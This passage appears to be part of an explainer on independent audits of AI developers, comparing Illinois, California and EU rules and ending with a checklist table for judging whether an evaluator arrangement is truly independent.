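Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which requires independent audits of large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any. The 2025 text of another California measure, AB 1405, provides for a state register of AI auditors to open by January 2027, with a way for the public to report misconduct. A register could help expose auditors who sell lenient audits, but it would not by itself require any company to have an audit.

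Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose the most serious risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show they comply with legal duties that began to apply on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach those duties.

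Making audits compulsory does not ensure that they are accurate. Gujarat's audits had been compulsory for more than a decade when auditors were passing most of the factories that broke the particulate limit. The EU's rules for very large online platforms, such as Facebook, require each platform to pay for a yearly independent audit. The rules restrict the auditor's other business with the platform, but the platform still chooses the auditor. Legislators writing audit rules for AI could have a public body choose and pay the auditors.

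### A checklist for judging an arrangement

Readers of an evaluator's report, or of a company's announcement that it has hired an evaluator, can ask the following questions. If the company can suppress the findings, or nobody will act on them, good answers to the other questions matter little.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | A regulator or other third party, or a random draw | The company, which can also end the arrangement at will |
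| Who pays? | A central fund or independent donors | The company, which also buys other services from the evaluator |
| Who sets the questions? | The evaluator can add its own | The company, and the evaluator cannot go beyond them |
| What can the evaluator see? | Raw records from training, internal use and incidents | Summaries, or only the finished model |
| Can staff speak privately? | Yes, with written protection from discipline | Only approved staff, or with the company's knowledge |
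| Who decides what to publish? | The evaluator, apart from narrow redactions set in advance | The company must approve the report |
| Can readers see the limits? | The report lists redactions, refusals and unanswered questions | The report gives only a verdict |
| Does anyone re-check the work? | A second evaluator repeats some of it | Nobody outside the arrangement can |
| What follows a bad finding? | Someone with authority must respond by a set date | The company decides whether to respond |
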